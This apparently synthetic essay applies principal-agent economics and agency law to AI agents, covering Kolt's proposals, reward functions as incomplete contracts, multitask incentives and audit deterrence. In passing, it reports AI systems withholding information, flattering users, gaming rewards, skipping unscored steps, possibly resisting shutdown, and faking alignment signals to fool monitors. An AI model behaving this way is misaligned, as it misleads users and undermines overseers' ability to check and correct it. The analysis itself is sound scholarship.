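# Principal-agent theory and agency costs in the governance of AI agents

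## Agency relationships in economics and law, and what an AI agent is

Principal-agent theory is the part of economics that studies delegation. One party, the principal, hands a task to another, the agent, who makes decisions on the principal's behalf. Shareholders delegate to managers, clients to lawyers, and homeowners to brokers. The common law has an older body of rules, the law of agency, which determines when one person can bind another and what the two owe each other. In the last few years, software companies have begun to sell AI systems that plan and carry out tasks for people, which they also call agents.

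Writers disagree about how much of what economists and lawyers know about human agents applies to AI agents. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) considers economics and law together and argues that they identify the right problems but that their usual remedies may fail. Some writers expect more than Kolt does from the comparison with human agents, and others expect less. Economists and lawyers mean different things by "agent", so the dispute is hard to follow without knowing both meanings.

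### What delegation costs

Adam Smith complained in 1776 that the directors of joint-stock companies, who manage other people's money, could not be expected to watch over it as anxiously as partners watch over their own. Jensen and Meckling (1976) opened *Theory of the Firm* with that passage and gave economics its standard definition of an agency relationship. They defined it as a contract under which one or more people engage someone else to perform a service for them and delegate some of the decisions to that person. If both sides look after their own interests, the agent will not always decide as the principal would like, and the principal can reduce this divergence only at a cost.

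A landlord who lives abroad pays a letting manager to find tenants and look after her flat (the sums here are invented). She spends £300 a year on an independent inspection, which is a form of monitoring. Jensen and Meckling use that word broadly, to cover budget limits, pay schemes and operating rules as well as observation, so it also includes her rule that any repair above £500 needs her approval and the evenings she spends approving repairs. The manager pays £150 a year for a policy that compensates landlords if rent goes missing. This is bonding, money the agent spends to guarantee that he will not do certain harmful things, or that the principal will be compensated if he does. The manager earns a fee for each letting, so he still takes the first decent applicant when another fortnight's search would have found a better one. As a result, the flat brings in £480 a year less than it could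 have, and this shortfall is the residual loss. The three sums add up to £930 in agency costs.

Even a well-designed arrangement can leave a residual loss. A second inspection might recover £200 of the £480 but cost another £300, so a sensible landlord would do without it. Jensen and Meckling define the residual loss as what remains when both sides have already chosen the best amount of monitoring and bonding, and they hold that an arrangement can be efficient even if a manager fails to get the most value for the owners. The landlord's real alternative is to let the flat herself from abroad, which could easily cost her more than £930.

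Jensen and Meckling found the same problem at every level of management, in universities, unions and the property market, and even in the writing of their own joint article, where neither author was clearly the other's principal. They also noticed that agency costs accumulate from one level to the next. A manager cannot perfectly control his subordinates either, so the landlord bears some of the agency costs that arise between the manager and the plumber he hires.

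### Hidden information and diverging aims

The landlord has trouble because the manager wants a quick fee, which is not her goal, and because he knows things she does not.

Economists divide the second source by its timing. Before the landlord hires a manager, she cannot tell careful managers from careless ones, a problem called adverse selection, or hidden information. If she will pay only what an average manager is worth, the careful ones, whose work costs more, may leave the trade. George Akerlof described this effect in the used-car market in 1970. After she hires a manager, she cannot see how hard he looks for tenants, a problem called moral hazard, or hidden action. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, adds non-verifiability, where the landlord sees what happened but could not prove it to a court.

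Diverging aims and hidden information are separate conditions. LaCroix goes further and holds that, between humans, diverging aims are neither sufficient nor necessary for a principal-agent problem. Standard economics agrees that they are not sufficient. In the idealised model, a landlord who saw everything her manager saw could write a contract that paid him for good lettings and docked his pay for hasty ones, so his preference for quick fees would not harm her.

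Two parties with identical aims can still have a principal-agent problem, but it depends on which of them knows more. If a manager wants exactly what the landlord wants and merely knows more about the flat, he will use that knowledge as she would have used it. Problems arise when the landlord knows something the manager doesn't. Suppose she plans to move back into the flat in June but has not told him, and he signs a two-year lease. She suffers a real loss from delegation, which a phone call could have prevented but a bonus scheme could not. Similarly, a remedy that works on motives does nothing for a software agent that has not understood what the principal wants.

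### Agency in law

American courts rely on the Restatement of Agency, a scholarly summary of the case law now in its third version. Section 1.01, in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), defines agency as a fiduciary relationship, meaning one that carries a duty of loyalty. It arises when one person shows that she assents to another acting on her behalf and under her control, and the other agrees to do so.

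Both sides must assent, but their assent needs no particular form. DeMott explains in *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law* that the parties generally need no written contract and that the label they choose does not determine whether their relationship is an agency. If their agreement has the structure of an agency, a clause disclaiming fiduciary duties does not remove those duties. Control means that the principal can give new instructions during the relationship and can end the agent's authority at any time, even if doing so breaches a contract. In *Hollingsworth v. Perry*, the US Supreme Court held that the sponsors of a successful California ballot measure were not agents of the state when they defended the measure in court. The sponsors believed they were acting for California's voters, but they owed the state no fiduciary duty, and neither the state nor its citizens controlled them.

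An agent in this sense can change the principal's legal position towards other people. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) distinguishes these effects from the duties that agent and principal owe each other. When the letting manager signs a lease within his authority, the landlord must honour it. If she has privately told him never to accept tenants with dogs, she cannot rely on that limit against a tenant to whom he appears to have the usual powers of a letting manager. Once he knows about the damp in the bathroom, the law treats her as knowing about it too, provided the fact matters to his job.

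Inwardly, the agent owes the principal four main duties, which DeMott sets out with the cases behind them:

- Loyalty: to act for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the relationship. This rules out taking benefits from third parties, dealing with the principal for the other side, competing with her, and using her property or secrets for anyone else.
- Obedience: to stay within the authority granted and follow lawful instructions.
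- Care: to work with the care, competence and diligence normal for agents in similar circumstances.
- Disclosure: to make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that matter to the agent's duties.

The principal can consent to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal. Under the American Law Institute's rules, the agent must first disclose the material facts and deal with her fairly. Her consent must cover a specific act or a type of act she could expect in the ordinary course, so a general waiver of loyalty does not count.

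Law and economics also assess loyalty differently. If the manager takes a secret £50 from a plumber who does good work at the market price, the landlord loses nothing. An economist would record no residual loss, but the manager has still breached his legal duty. DeMott notes that an agent who takes a bribe is liable even if the principal cannot show any harm and even if the agent honestly expected none.

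### Why the economic sense is wider

DeMott writes that legal agents represent someone, whereas economists use the term for a wide range of relationships in which one person's conduct affects another's interests. The difference is clearest in the relationship between a corporation's stockholders and its manager, which Jensen and Meckling built their theory on and call a pure agency relationship. In law, a company's officers are agents of the company, not of its stockholders. Kolt points out that, according to the Restatement's own introduction, shareholders and directors do not have a relationship of "true agency" either. People who co-author an article bear agency costs on Jensen and Meckling's account, but they too would fail the legal test unless one had agreed to work under the other's control.

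Neither definition covers software if read literally. Jensen and Meckling refer to persons who engage another person. A comment in the Restatement, which Kolt quotes, states that a computer program cannot act as a principal or an agent, and that "at present" such programs are instruments of the people who use them. Kolt describes this as the apparent consensus but cites several scholars who would treat a sufficiently autonomous program as an agent. Kolt's article uses the structure and vocabulary of agency law to analyse AI agents without claiming that the law already applies to them. Economists and lawyers who apply agency theory to AI therefore either argue by analogy or apply the theory to the people and companies around the program.

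### How an AI agent works

Computer scientists use the word "agent" without its economic and legal connotations. In the leading AI textbook, which Kolt cites, an agent is just something that acts, though a computer agent should also operate autonomously, perceive its surroundings, persist over time and pursue goals.

Systems now sold as AI agents consist of a language model and the ordinary software around it, which engineers call scaffolding. The model only produces text. The scaffolding turns some of that text into actions and feeds the results back to the model. Kolt sorts the scaffolding's resources into planning, memory and tools, and a shopping task illustrates all three. Suppose a user types, "Buy me a washing machine for under £500 that fits a 60-centimetre gap, delivered by Friday."

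The model first writes a plan that breaks the job into steps: find machines of the right width, compare prices, check delivery dates and place the order. It then produces a line of text that the scaffolding treats as a search request. The scaffolding runs the search and returns the results as text, which the model uses to produce its next request. Because the job may involve more text than the model can process at once, the scaffolding stores notes outside the model, such as the width of the gap and the shops already ruled out, and retrieves them when they are needed. Tools are connections to other software, such as a search engine, a company's private data or a payment service for which the user has supplied credentials. Operator, which OpenAI released in January 2025 as its first AI agent, uses a web browser by typing, clicking and scrolling as a person would.

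An agent can also hand part of the job to another agent, such as a second copy of the model whose only task is to compare delivery dates. AutoGPT, an early and not very reliable system, could create such subagents. It asked the user to authorise certain actions, a requirement that its makers planned to relax over time.

Unlike a chatbot, which answers and then waits, an AI agent repeats this loop until the model reports that the job is done or the scaffolding stops it. It can therefore take on long, loosely specified work. Kolt's examples include market research, customer interviews and managing an entire sales pipeline. An even looser example, borrowed from Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, is the instruction to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. That instruction does not specify which goods to sell or what the agent may say to customers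 to sell them.

Even in the washing machine example, the user has not specified noise, running costs or the length of the guarantee, so the agent decides them when it chooses a machine. This is delegated decision-making in Jensen and Meckling's sense, whether or not an AI agent counts as a "person". It also involves hidden information. Before the purchase, the user can hardly tell whether a general-purpose assistant is good at choosing appliances, and afterwards she cannot see the better offers on pages the agent never opened.

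LaCroix argues that an AI system has no values of its own to begin with, only an objective that people have programmed, and that its aims diverge from theirs because no one can write that objective down completely and correctly. On this view, a faulty objective is enough to cause the problem in an AI system, although LaCroix denies that diverging aims are enough between humans.

### The parties around an AI agent

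The landlord had one manager, but the user with the washing machine deals with a chain of parties, most of whom she will never notice. Suppose she reached the assistant through the app of a price-comparison firm. That firm is the deployer. It offers the agent to the public, has given it standing instructions, and earns £20 from certain shops for each sale. The developer trained the underlying model, decided what the model should refuse to do, and charges the deployer for each use. The seller is the shop, which wants its own machine chosen and writes the product page that the agent reads. The neighbour downstairs is an outsider, whose ceiling is damaged if the agent books the cheapest installer and the hose comes loose.

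The user is clearly a principal under the economic definition, because she wanted a service and left some of the decisions to whoever provides it. The shop is also a principal, because it pays the deployer £20 for each customer it brings, and so is the deployer, which has engaged the developer. A single run of the software therefore serves several delegations, each with its own agency costs, and an outcome that harms one principal may benefit another. If the agent picks a machine that costs £30 more from a shop that pays commission, the user has a residual loss and the shop gains a sale.

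The legal test does not settle the question either. The program cannot be an agent in law, so the natural candidate for agent is the deployer, and whether it qualifies depends on what it agreed to do and under whose control. Kolt quotes a Restatement comment on the same ambiguity among human intermediaries, who may be acting for one side, for both, as subagents, or only as service providers.

Each of those readings fits some of the facts. If the deployer is the user's agent, it may not keep the £20 unless she has given informed consent. If it is the shop's agent, she is an ordinary customer who must protect her own interests. If it acts for both in the sale, the American Law Institute's rules require it to tell each about the other and to deal fairly with both. If it only supplies a tool, it owes her none of an agent's duties, and she must rely on her contract and consumer law. The developer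 could be another supplier or a subagent, someone the agent appoints to do part of the work. As DeMott explains, a subagent owes duties both to the agent who appointed it and to the original principal.

Control should decide between these readings, but the user, the deployer and the developer share it. The user sets the price limit and can cancel the job. The deployer's standing instructions determine which shops the agent looks at first, and the developer's training shapes how the model responds to both the user and the deployer. The roles may also change partway through, since under the Restatement one actor can occupy different roles at successive points in the same dealings. For example, the deployer might act for the user while the software compares prices and for the shop once it takes the payment.

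The neighbour downstairs is harder to classify. LaCroix would allow people affected by an AI system to count among its principals, arguing that one cannot ask whether a system is aligned without asking for whom. This use of the term is broader than either the economic or the legal one. The neighbour engaged nobody, agreed to nothing and has no power to give instructions, so he is a third party both for Jensen and Meckling and in law. He would have to rely on the part of the law that deals with third parties, such as the rule that an employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work. That rule helps him if the installer was somebody's employee, but it does not cover the choice of installer, because no employee made it.

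## The view that agency theory finds the right problems but its usual remedies fail

Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (first circulated in April 2024 and published in the *Notre Dame Law Review* in 2026) argues that people who delegate work to an AI agent will face the same problems as people who delegate it to a human. Economists and lawyers understand those problems well, but they designed their remedies for agents who want money and care about their reputation.

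Computer scientists call this the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting a system to pursue what people want when they cannot fully write it down. Kolt quotes Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook, who says that things usually go wrong when a designer leaves out something she cares about and the system finds a solution that pushes it to an extreme. For example, an agent running an online shop may reach its profit target, which is easy to measure, by dubious methods that nobody thought to measure.

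### Four problems in one instruction

Kolt's main example is Suleyman's instruction to an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform. The first problem, hidden information, affects the user both before and after she delegates. Goals that are hard to specify beforehand are usually hard to check afterwards. For instance, she can see the account balance but can't easily tell whether the agent earned the money honestly.

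Kolt thinks it reasonable to extend a human agent's duty of disclosure to an AI agent, but researchers cannot yet establish what such a system "knows" or whether the system reports it accurately. Researchers have found AI systems strategically withholding information and flattering their users, so Kolt considers it out of date to argue, as earlier legal writers did, that honesty is not an issue because a machine merely follows its program.

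The second problem is authority, since the instruction does not name the platform. Under the Restatement, an agent must reasonably infer what the principal wants, and must sometimes ask. Kolt concludes that the two parties keep working out the agent's authority as the job goes on. A flat rule against illegal conduct would help, but he expects AI agents to need subtler rules of interpretation. He also suggests training them to be uncertain about the user's goals, so that they ask more often. But answering each question takes up some of the time she hoped to save.

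Kolt finds limited but growing evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own, though his argument about loyalty does not depend on it. Profit-making companies build these agents, and an agent could use the shopkeeper's confidential data to write personalised marketing or train another model. She may never learn that the conflict exists, and she could not write instructions against every version of it. Human agents owe a duty of loyalty, so their principals need not list every form of betrayal in advance.

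Kolt admits that translating this duty into software is, on some level, the alignment problem over again. The legal concept therefore describes the goal but not how an engineer could achieve it. Riedl and Desai, in *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), make much the same complaint about Kolt's article as a whole, that it offers no concrete technical way to put its ideals into practice. They propose adding lessons from agency law to the training that developers already use to shape a model's behaviour.

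The fourth problem begins when the agent passes work on. Suppose the shop agent starts a second agent to write product descriptions and hires a person to photograph the stock. The common law's general rule is that an agent may not appoint a subagent. Kolt sets out two exceptions from the Restatement:

- The agent reasonably believes, from something the principal has said or done, that she consents.
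- In an emergency or other unforeseen circumstances, the agent cannot reach the principal and must act to protect her interests.

Neither exception fits the shop well. The user said nothing about helpers, and it is unclear what it would mean for a program to "reasonably believe" that she consents. The second exception would seldom apply to an agent that can message her at any moment, unless the trouble unfolds faster than she can read the message. The Restatement also makes an agent who appoints a subagent responsible to the principal for the subagent's actions. A program cannot bear that responsibility, so the principal loses the protection that makes subagents tolerable, a difficulty Kolt does not draw out.

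Kolt asks whether a subagent should report only to the agent that created it or also to the human at the top, and how it should act when their instructions conflict. Stopping the first agent may not be enough if its subagents are still running. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026), a computer science position paper, argues that we should expect hidden information even between programs, because each subagent receives only the inputs for its own task and looking inside a model would not reliably reveal what it intends.

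Anthropic tried something close to the retail example in 2025, on a far smaller scale, when it asked its Claude model to run an office vending machine at a profit. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, describe how the agent spotted a demand for speciality drinks and found suppliers, but had lost money by the end of the month. It sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. The trial supports what Kolt writes about hidden quality, because the early successes gave little warning of the losses. It is weaker evidence on loyalty, since the agent served its principal badly mostly because its customers outwitted it.

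### Why the usual remedies fail

A shop owner might give a human manager a share of the profits or threaten to dock his pay. Both methods rely on his self-interest, but Kolt cites Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey's observation that "robots don't necessarily care about money" and will maximise whatever their programmers tell them to. A developer might one day make an AI agent care about money, but Kolt, drawing on the philosopher Matthew Oliver, thinks this could backfire because a program that cared about its own resources would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for someone else. That is the problem agency law tries to solve. Kolt adds that many of AI agents' failures come from a lack of competence, which a bonus would not fix.

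This part of the argument is persuasive about pay. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also holds that incentive pay does not work on an artificial agent. But *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* defends a wider idea of incentive design, in which the designer can also limit the outcomes open to the agents. For example, if the designer makes it impossible for a shop agent to sell below cost, the agent needs no incentive to avoid doing so.

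Monitoring of human agents is incomplete too. Clients often hire specialists for skills they lack themselves, so they cannot judge the work. Kolt argues that AI agents make this worse. They may act faster than anyone can follow and do things no supervisor would think to look for, and a company can copy one system as often as it likes. Their work may also be hard to assess at the time, as most business decisions are. If the shop agent spent $40,000 on garden furniture in March, nobody could say for certain that week whether it had made a mistake.

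More human supervisors would not solve this. Kolt cites Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, who argue that companies build these systems to improve on human performance, so relying on humans to check how well they perform is circular. A person who reviewed every price change would also slow the shop to her own pace, leaving the user with little advantage over hiring her to run it.

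Kolt therefore considers using AI agents to monitor other AI agents. Economists have studied people in this role, such as employees who monitor each other, and AI researchers are developing a software version called "scalable oversight". A monitoring agent could keep up with the speed and volume of the work. Kolt calls the idea promising but potentially perilous, because the monitor can have the same faults as the agent it watches. If people come to rely on it and check less themselves, one failure could do widespread damage. A monitor also only detects problems, so someone still has to act on what it finds.

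In its second vending trial, Anthropic added another AI agent as "CEO". According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the business did much better in Anthropic's own offices. Anthropic had also improved the models and the other oversight tools, so the trial does not show how much the CEO contributed. At the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. One would expect such failures if the supervisor shared the weaknesses of the agent below it, but a single trial in one newsroom cannot establish that it did.

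The remaining remedy is enforcement. A principal can dismiss a human agent, the law can fine or imprison him, and other people can shun him. Kolt points out that shutting down a software agent in the middle of important work may be expensive. The shop would still have stock in a warehouse and customers waiting for parcels. He also cites research on agents that might resist being shut down. Fines, prison and shame do not deter a system that doesn't value money, freedom or its reputation. Making it value freedom would be a particularly bad idea, because it would then have a reason to resist being shut down. *AI Agents are not ready*, which tests AI agents against the duties of American agency law, likewise concludes that liability cannot deter them.

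### What Kolt proposes

Kolt builds his own strategy on three principles he calls inclusivity, visibility and liability. They do not all relate in the same way to the agency theory he starts from.

Visibility follows most directly from agency theory because it addresses the problem of hidden information. He draws on proposals for identifiers that show when an AI agent is involved in a transaction, real-time surveillance of what agents do, and logs of their actions. Outside auditors would get more access to the underlying models, including their code and training data. He also notes that an AI agent is in some ways easier to watch than a person. It can automatically record everything it does, and developers can read its intermediate reasoning, although that text may not reflect how it reached a decision. Unlike letting managers, AI agents can also be deliberately built to deceive, and researchers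 have done this to test whether safety measures would work on them.

These advantages are hard to reconcile with his pessimism about monitoring. A log can record actions that happen too fast for a human to observe. The user cannot learn from it whether the garden furniture was a good buy, but she can see that the agent bought it, when, and on what information. In *Theory of the Firm* the principal pays for monitoring because she benefits from it, whereas much of the monitoring Kolt has in mind would serve auditors and regulators. This may be sensible. Eliza Mik, who reviewed the article for Jotwell in 2025, doubts that the average user would study technical information about an agent even if it were available. Mik also thinks the reasoning behind a model's individual outputs will stay opaque, a problem that record-keeping does not solve.

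Under the Restatement, a principal is liable for harm caused by her own negligence in selecting, training or supervising an agent. Kolt would apply a comparable rule to those who design, deploy and supervise AI agents, but he rejects making liability depend only on control. Oliver had noticed that such a rule would reward operators for controlling their programs less, because they would then owe less. Kolt would instead consider who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it.

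He also doubts that the law should limit liability to foreseeable harm, as agency law does, when AI agents are so unpredictable. He is wary of the rule that agents with special skills must take more care, because large developers might respond by refusing to build specialist agents, leaving that work to smaller companies that would do it less safely.

Inclusivity is the principle with the least support in agency theory. Kolt objects to aligning one agent with one person, because an agent running a shop could serve its owner faithfully while pricing unfairly or buying goods that do great environmental harm. He wants agents to be loyal to a wider set of interests. He points out that the law already lets one agent serve several principals and can require a trustee to treat several beneficiaries impartially. But those rules concern people to whom the agent already owes a duty, and the shop's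 customers and the public are not among them.

The duty of loyalty that Kolt invokes for the user requires the agent to put her first, so a wider loyalty would sometimes conflict with it. He quotes Lina Khan and David Pozen, who warn that a fiduciary with sharply opposed loyalties "teeters on the edge of contradiction". He offers no rule for deciding whose interests should prevail, and calls this an open question. One of his examples is a sale in which the buyer and the seller each use an agent from the same company. There may be good moral reasons to make AI agents consider outsiders' interests, but the theory of delegation cannot supply them.

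### Whether failed remedies call for new infrastructure

Kolt concludes that AI agents need new technical and legal infrastructure because the conventional remedies do not transfer. His argument does not fully support that conclusion, because it shows only that nobody can usefully pay or punish the program. The companies that train and run the program have money, managers and reputations, so they still respond to incentives. A deployer that had to refund half of every loss from an unauthorised purchase would have a reason to cap the shop agent's daily spending.

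Kolt recognises that incentives can still work on the developers and operators of AI agents even though they fail on the agents themselves, and much of his own programme depends on this. One purpose of his liability principle is to make developers and operators more careful. In a footnote he cites Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira, who argue that producers of AI systems may be highly sensitive to their reputations and could perhaps train their agents accordingly. Another footnote mentions Lawrence Solum's point that corporations raise a similar difficulty about punishment. Courts cannot imprison a corporation, but they fine it and expect the people who run it to respond.

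His three headings also leave out bonding, the part of agency costs that seems to suit software best. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats monitoring and bonding as the remedies that remain without incentive pay, and counts limits built into the agent as bonding. If such a limit lets the shop agent spend $5,000 without asking instead of $500, the user has fewer purchases to review, but a single mistake can cost her ten times as much.

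Some of the necessary infrastructure may already exist. Desai and Riedl (2026) argue that ordinary software engineering meets several of the concerns of agency law, arguably more strongly than the law disciplines a human agent. They point to the internet's client-server design, in which one program sends a request and another decides whether to carry it out. A payment server can decline a transaction that exceeds the agent's authority, whereas a human manager who exceeds his authority may bind his principal first and face a lawsuit later. The server's check protects the user against an agent that overspends, but not against one that spends a permitted sum foolishly.

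Lawyers have a similar dispute about liability. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) describes many scholars as technological exceptionalists, who assume that existing tort law (the law of civil wrongs) cannot handle AI that is opaque and unpredictable. Kolt is more cautious and usually writes that a remedy "might" fail. But human agents are also opaque, and principals have always accepted some residual loss. To justify new institutions, Kolt would need to show that they would handle AI agents better than existing ones do, after accounting for the costs of each, which his article does not do.

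The reply that developers respond to incentives also has limits. A developer can take precautions only against harm it can roughly anticipate. *Acting with AI* (2026) points out that an agent working through many steps may cause harm in a way that the user did not fully choose and the developer did not specifically foresee. Lee, in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, argues that current agency law lacks the tools to reason about the developer's part in a transaction made through its agent. Gardhouse and colleagues find a related weakness in the EU's AI Act, which lawmakers drafted before AI agents were widely used. The Act divides duties among model providers, system providers and deployers, and relies on providers to disclose what the others need to know. Their article argues that this leaves responsibility for AI agents scattered. Kolt is one of its three authors, so the article develops his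 position rather than independently confirming it.

The case for new infrastructure is strongest when nobody can tell whose agent did the damage. In a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan argues that existing doctrines, including strict liability, fail when there is no one to bear responsibility, and that making the software a legal person would not give it assets or provide a way to stop it. She instead proposes a system of registration, identification, verification, financial responsibility, traceability and suspension, drawn from the rules for aircraft, ships, drones, driverless cars and motor carriers. Most of these parts already exist, though applying them to AI agents would be new. The system is meant to identify a person or company on whom the old incentives can work.

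In *How to Count AIs* (2026), Arbel, Goldstein and Salib agree that putting pressure on the human principal will often help, but they do not think it will be enough in an economy with billions of AI actors. They want the law to be able to hold AI agents themselves accountable, which would first require a way to identify individual agents with stable, coherent goals. A penalty would deter such an agent only if it had something it wanted to keep, and that would bring back Oliver's conflict of interest.

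## The view that incentive theory applies to how AI agents are trained and checked

Kolt doubts that pay or punishment can influence a program. Some economists and computer scientists would answer that developers routinely give programs incentives during training. In reinforcement learning, a common way to train AI agents, the model attempts a task many times and a scoring rule, called the reward function, gives each attempt a number. The training software then adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This works whether or not the model cares about its score. If a reward function shapes a model's behaviour as a pay scheme shapes an employee's, a badly designed reward function should go wrong in ways that economists already understand.

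### Reward functions as incomplete contracts

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compared reward functions to contracts years before companies sold AI agents to the public. The paper starts from an ideal that economists call the complete contingent contract, which specifies what the agent will receive for every action in every possible situation. If such a contract were properly enforced, a purely self-interested agent would still do what the principal wanted. A perfect reward function would have the same effect on an AI system, because it would score every action correctly in every situation.

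Nobody manages to write such a contract. The parties overlook some circumstances, decide that others are not worth the drafting time, and leave out conditions that no court could verify. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find a counterpart to each in reward design. A designer overlooks a situation, saves on engineering, or wants to reward something that no known training technique can capture. When OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, the system learned to circle the same targets and never finished the race. Some gaps are deliberate. Two firms may leave a contract vague because they expect to know more next year and would rather renegotiate then. Similarly, a developer may release a system with a rough reward function and plan to improve it.

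They conclude that faulty rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, so designers should look for the best imperfect reward function, as economists look for the best imperfect contract.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield accept that an AI system, unlike a human agent, gets its goal from its designer, as LaCroix also points out, so in principle the system's goal and the designer's need not conflict. But once a developer has trained the system on a reward function that departs from what people want, the system will act to score well even where this leaves them worse off. They call such a system "weakly strategic". A strongly strategic system would also resist changes to its reward function or manipulate the people in charge of it. They describe their ideas about that case as speculative. One is that a system's willingness to ask for human input could be a sign of good alignment, because a well-aligned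 system loses little by being corrected. They also note that a system could fake this sign by asking only about decisions on which it expects to agree with the human.

"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" applies the economics of ownership to weakly strategic systems. When a contract has gaps, someone must decide what happens in them, and joint profit is highest if the asset belongs to the party whose decisions in those gaps affect that profit most. Sometimes the best solution is to sell the firm to its manager, who then bears the consequences of everything he does. For software that labels photographs on a social network, the equivalent would be a reward that also reflects the network's size, advertising revenue and press coverage. Google's labelling software once tagged Black people as gorillas, which probably hurt the company on all these measures. But advertising revenue changes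 for many reasons, so the software would learn very little from it about any single label.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield put more weight on law than on economics. In their example, a robot has learned to carry boxes across an empty room for a reward per box. If a vase later appears in its path, the robot will knock it over. A person paid per box would walk around the vase, because courts, custom and the fear of a bad reputation add implied terms to her contract. A fixed rule against breaking things would not work, since the boxes might contain medical equipment that patients urgently need. The robot would have to consult outside norms, as a person does.

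A current language model has learned from a great deal of human writing, so it would probably infer that the vase matters. That inference supplies the content of the implied term, but not the damages or lost business that help enforce it for a human worker. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) still leave open which institutions markets will need once AI agents work in them.

All of this is argument by analogy. Economists have proved theorems about contracts between people who pursue their own interests. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield offer these theorems as a guide to what to investigate, without proving that they also hold for learning algorithms.

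### When the developer can measure only part of the job

The result with the clearest lesson for reward design comes from Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who in 1991 studied agents with several tasks of which the principal can measure only some. Take the agent that buys washing machines, with invented numbers. It can spend effort on getting an order placed within budget and on time, which the receipt will confirm. It can also spend effort on checking that the machine is reliable and suits the household, which nobody can score until years later. Call the two amounts of effort t1 and t2, and suppose the agent has 10 units for each job, perhaps a fixed allowance of computing time. The job is worth this much to the user:

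10√t1 + 10√t2

Because of the square roots, each extra unit of effort on an activity adds less than the one before. If the agent spent 6 units on the order and 4 on checking, the user would gain if it moved some effort to checking. She does best when another unit would add the same amount to either activity, which happens at 5 units each. The job is then worth 10√5 + 10√5, or 44.7.

Now suppose the developer rewards each unit of t1 and cannot reward t2. Each unit the agent moves from checking to ordering raises its score without changing the total of 10, so an agent that maximises its score ends with 10 and 0. The user gets 10√10, or 31.6, so a reward meant to help her has reduced the value she receives by 29%. A larger reward would not help, because the agent already puts all 10 units into t1.

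An employer could do better by paying a human agent a fixed wage. The agent would then gain nothing by favouring one activity, so he might as well split his time as she asks. He might also work less, but even if he put in only 5 units, split evenly, the job would be worth 10√2.5 + 10√2.5 = 31.6, the same as under the reward. In this example, a fixed wage is better than the reward as long as he puts in more than half his original effort.

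Schools that pay teachers a fixed salary rather than by test scores follow the same logic. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply it to self-driving cars. Rewarding a car for arriving quickly is easy, but rewarding it for letting other drivers in is hard, so the developer may need to weaken the reward for speed or the car will learn little about courtesy. Designers also tend to treat several tasks as one. For example, "get coffee" includes both getting coffee and avoiding hurting anyone in the break room.

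The calculation is a proof about an agent that maximises its reward with a fixed amount of effort, and parts of it fit a trained model poorly. A salaried teacher brings some interest in teaching to the job, but a model learns nothing from training that gives it no reward. The nearest equivalent to a fixed wage would be to train less hard on the measurable score and rely on what the model had already learned. Holmström and Milgrom also favoured weak incentives because workers dislike risk and want extra pay if their income depends on an unreliable measure. A model needs no such compensation, although it can still learn the wrong thing from an unreliable score.

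### Whether AI agents skip the steps nobody scores

Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, reports what looks like a test of the prediction. Shin gave six language models instructions about how to do a job and used the log of their tool calls to see whether they had followed them. In one task, the models had to go through fifty files, and a tool that processed the whole batch at once was available. These are the average rates of compliance for five kinds of instruction:

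| Instruction | Average compliance |
|---|---|
| Read each file individually | 0% |
| Find and mask personal data before analysing it | 4% |
| Read three sources one by one, compare them, then give a verdict | 20% |
| Read a file and report on it before going on to the next | 63% |
| Record a reason for each decision | 97% |

Shin explains the pattern with Holmström and Milgrom's model. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of the models' written answers. Raters like to see reasons, so training rewards a model for recording them. Raters cannot see the order in which the model opened the files, so training does not penalize it for taking a shortcut.

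The explanation is plausible, but the experiments do not establish it. Shin did not observe how the companies trained these models, and inferred what the training had rewarded largely from general knowledge of the method. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, the agent neglects one activity because another competes for the same effort. Each kind of task in the experiments had its own sessions, and none measured that competition. The models also differed more than one would expect if the explanation were correct. Claude Sonnet 4 always followed the instruction to compare sources, while none of the other five models did so in more than 16% of cases.

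The 0% figure also depends heavily on wording. It comes from a default condition in which, according to Shin, the request was "check these files". When the request included "do NOT batch read", four of the six models read between 90% and 100% of the files individually, although GPT-4o still read none that way. Under the default wording, a single correcting message in the middle of a session fixed the behaviour in all 30 sessions where Shin tried it. The reward functions had not changed between messages, so much of the gap seems to be a default habit that a clearer instruction can override. For the landlord, this is a small monitoring cost, provided she looks at the log.

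Shin also offers a proof that the gap is inevitable when training rewards only text. The proof correctly shows that two models can earn the same reward while behaving differently, which is useful. But to conclude that the gap is inevitable, Shin assumes that a model will take the shortcut when one is available, which is the point in dispute.

A more direct test would be to train two copies of the same model, rewarding one only for completed orders and giving the other a weaker reward for them, then count how often each checks a machine's reliability. Neither Shin nor Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield ran this test. Shin's study is also a single-author preprint and covers older models such as GPT-4o.

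### How often to check, and what the check can find

A developer that cannot score all of an AI agent's work can still inspect some of it at random. Gary Becker gave the basic condition for deterrence in a 1968 article about crime. Someone who would gain from breaking a rule will refrain if the probability of being caught, multiplied by the penalty, is at least as large as the gain.

Suppose an agent gains 10 points by breaking a rule and loses 50 if an auditor finds out. Auditing 20% of cases is enough to deter it, because 0.2 × 50 = 10. If the evidence survives only half the time, half the audits of violations find nothing, so the developer must audit 40% of cases. If it survives less than one time in five, even auditing every case will not deter the agent at this penalty.

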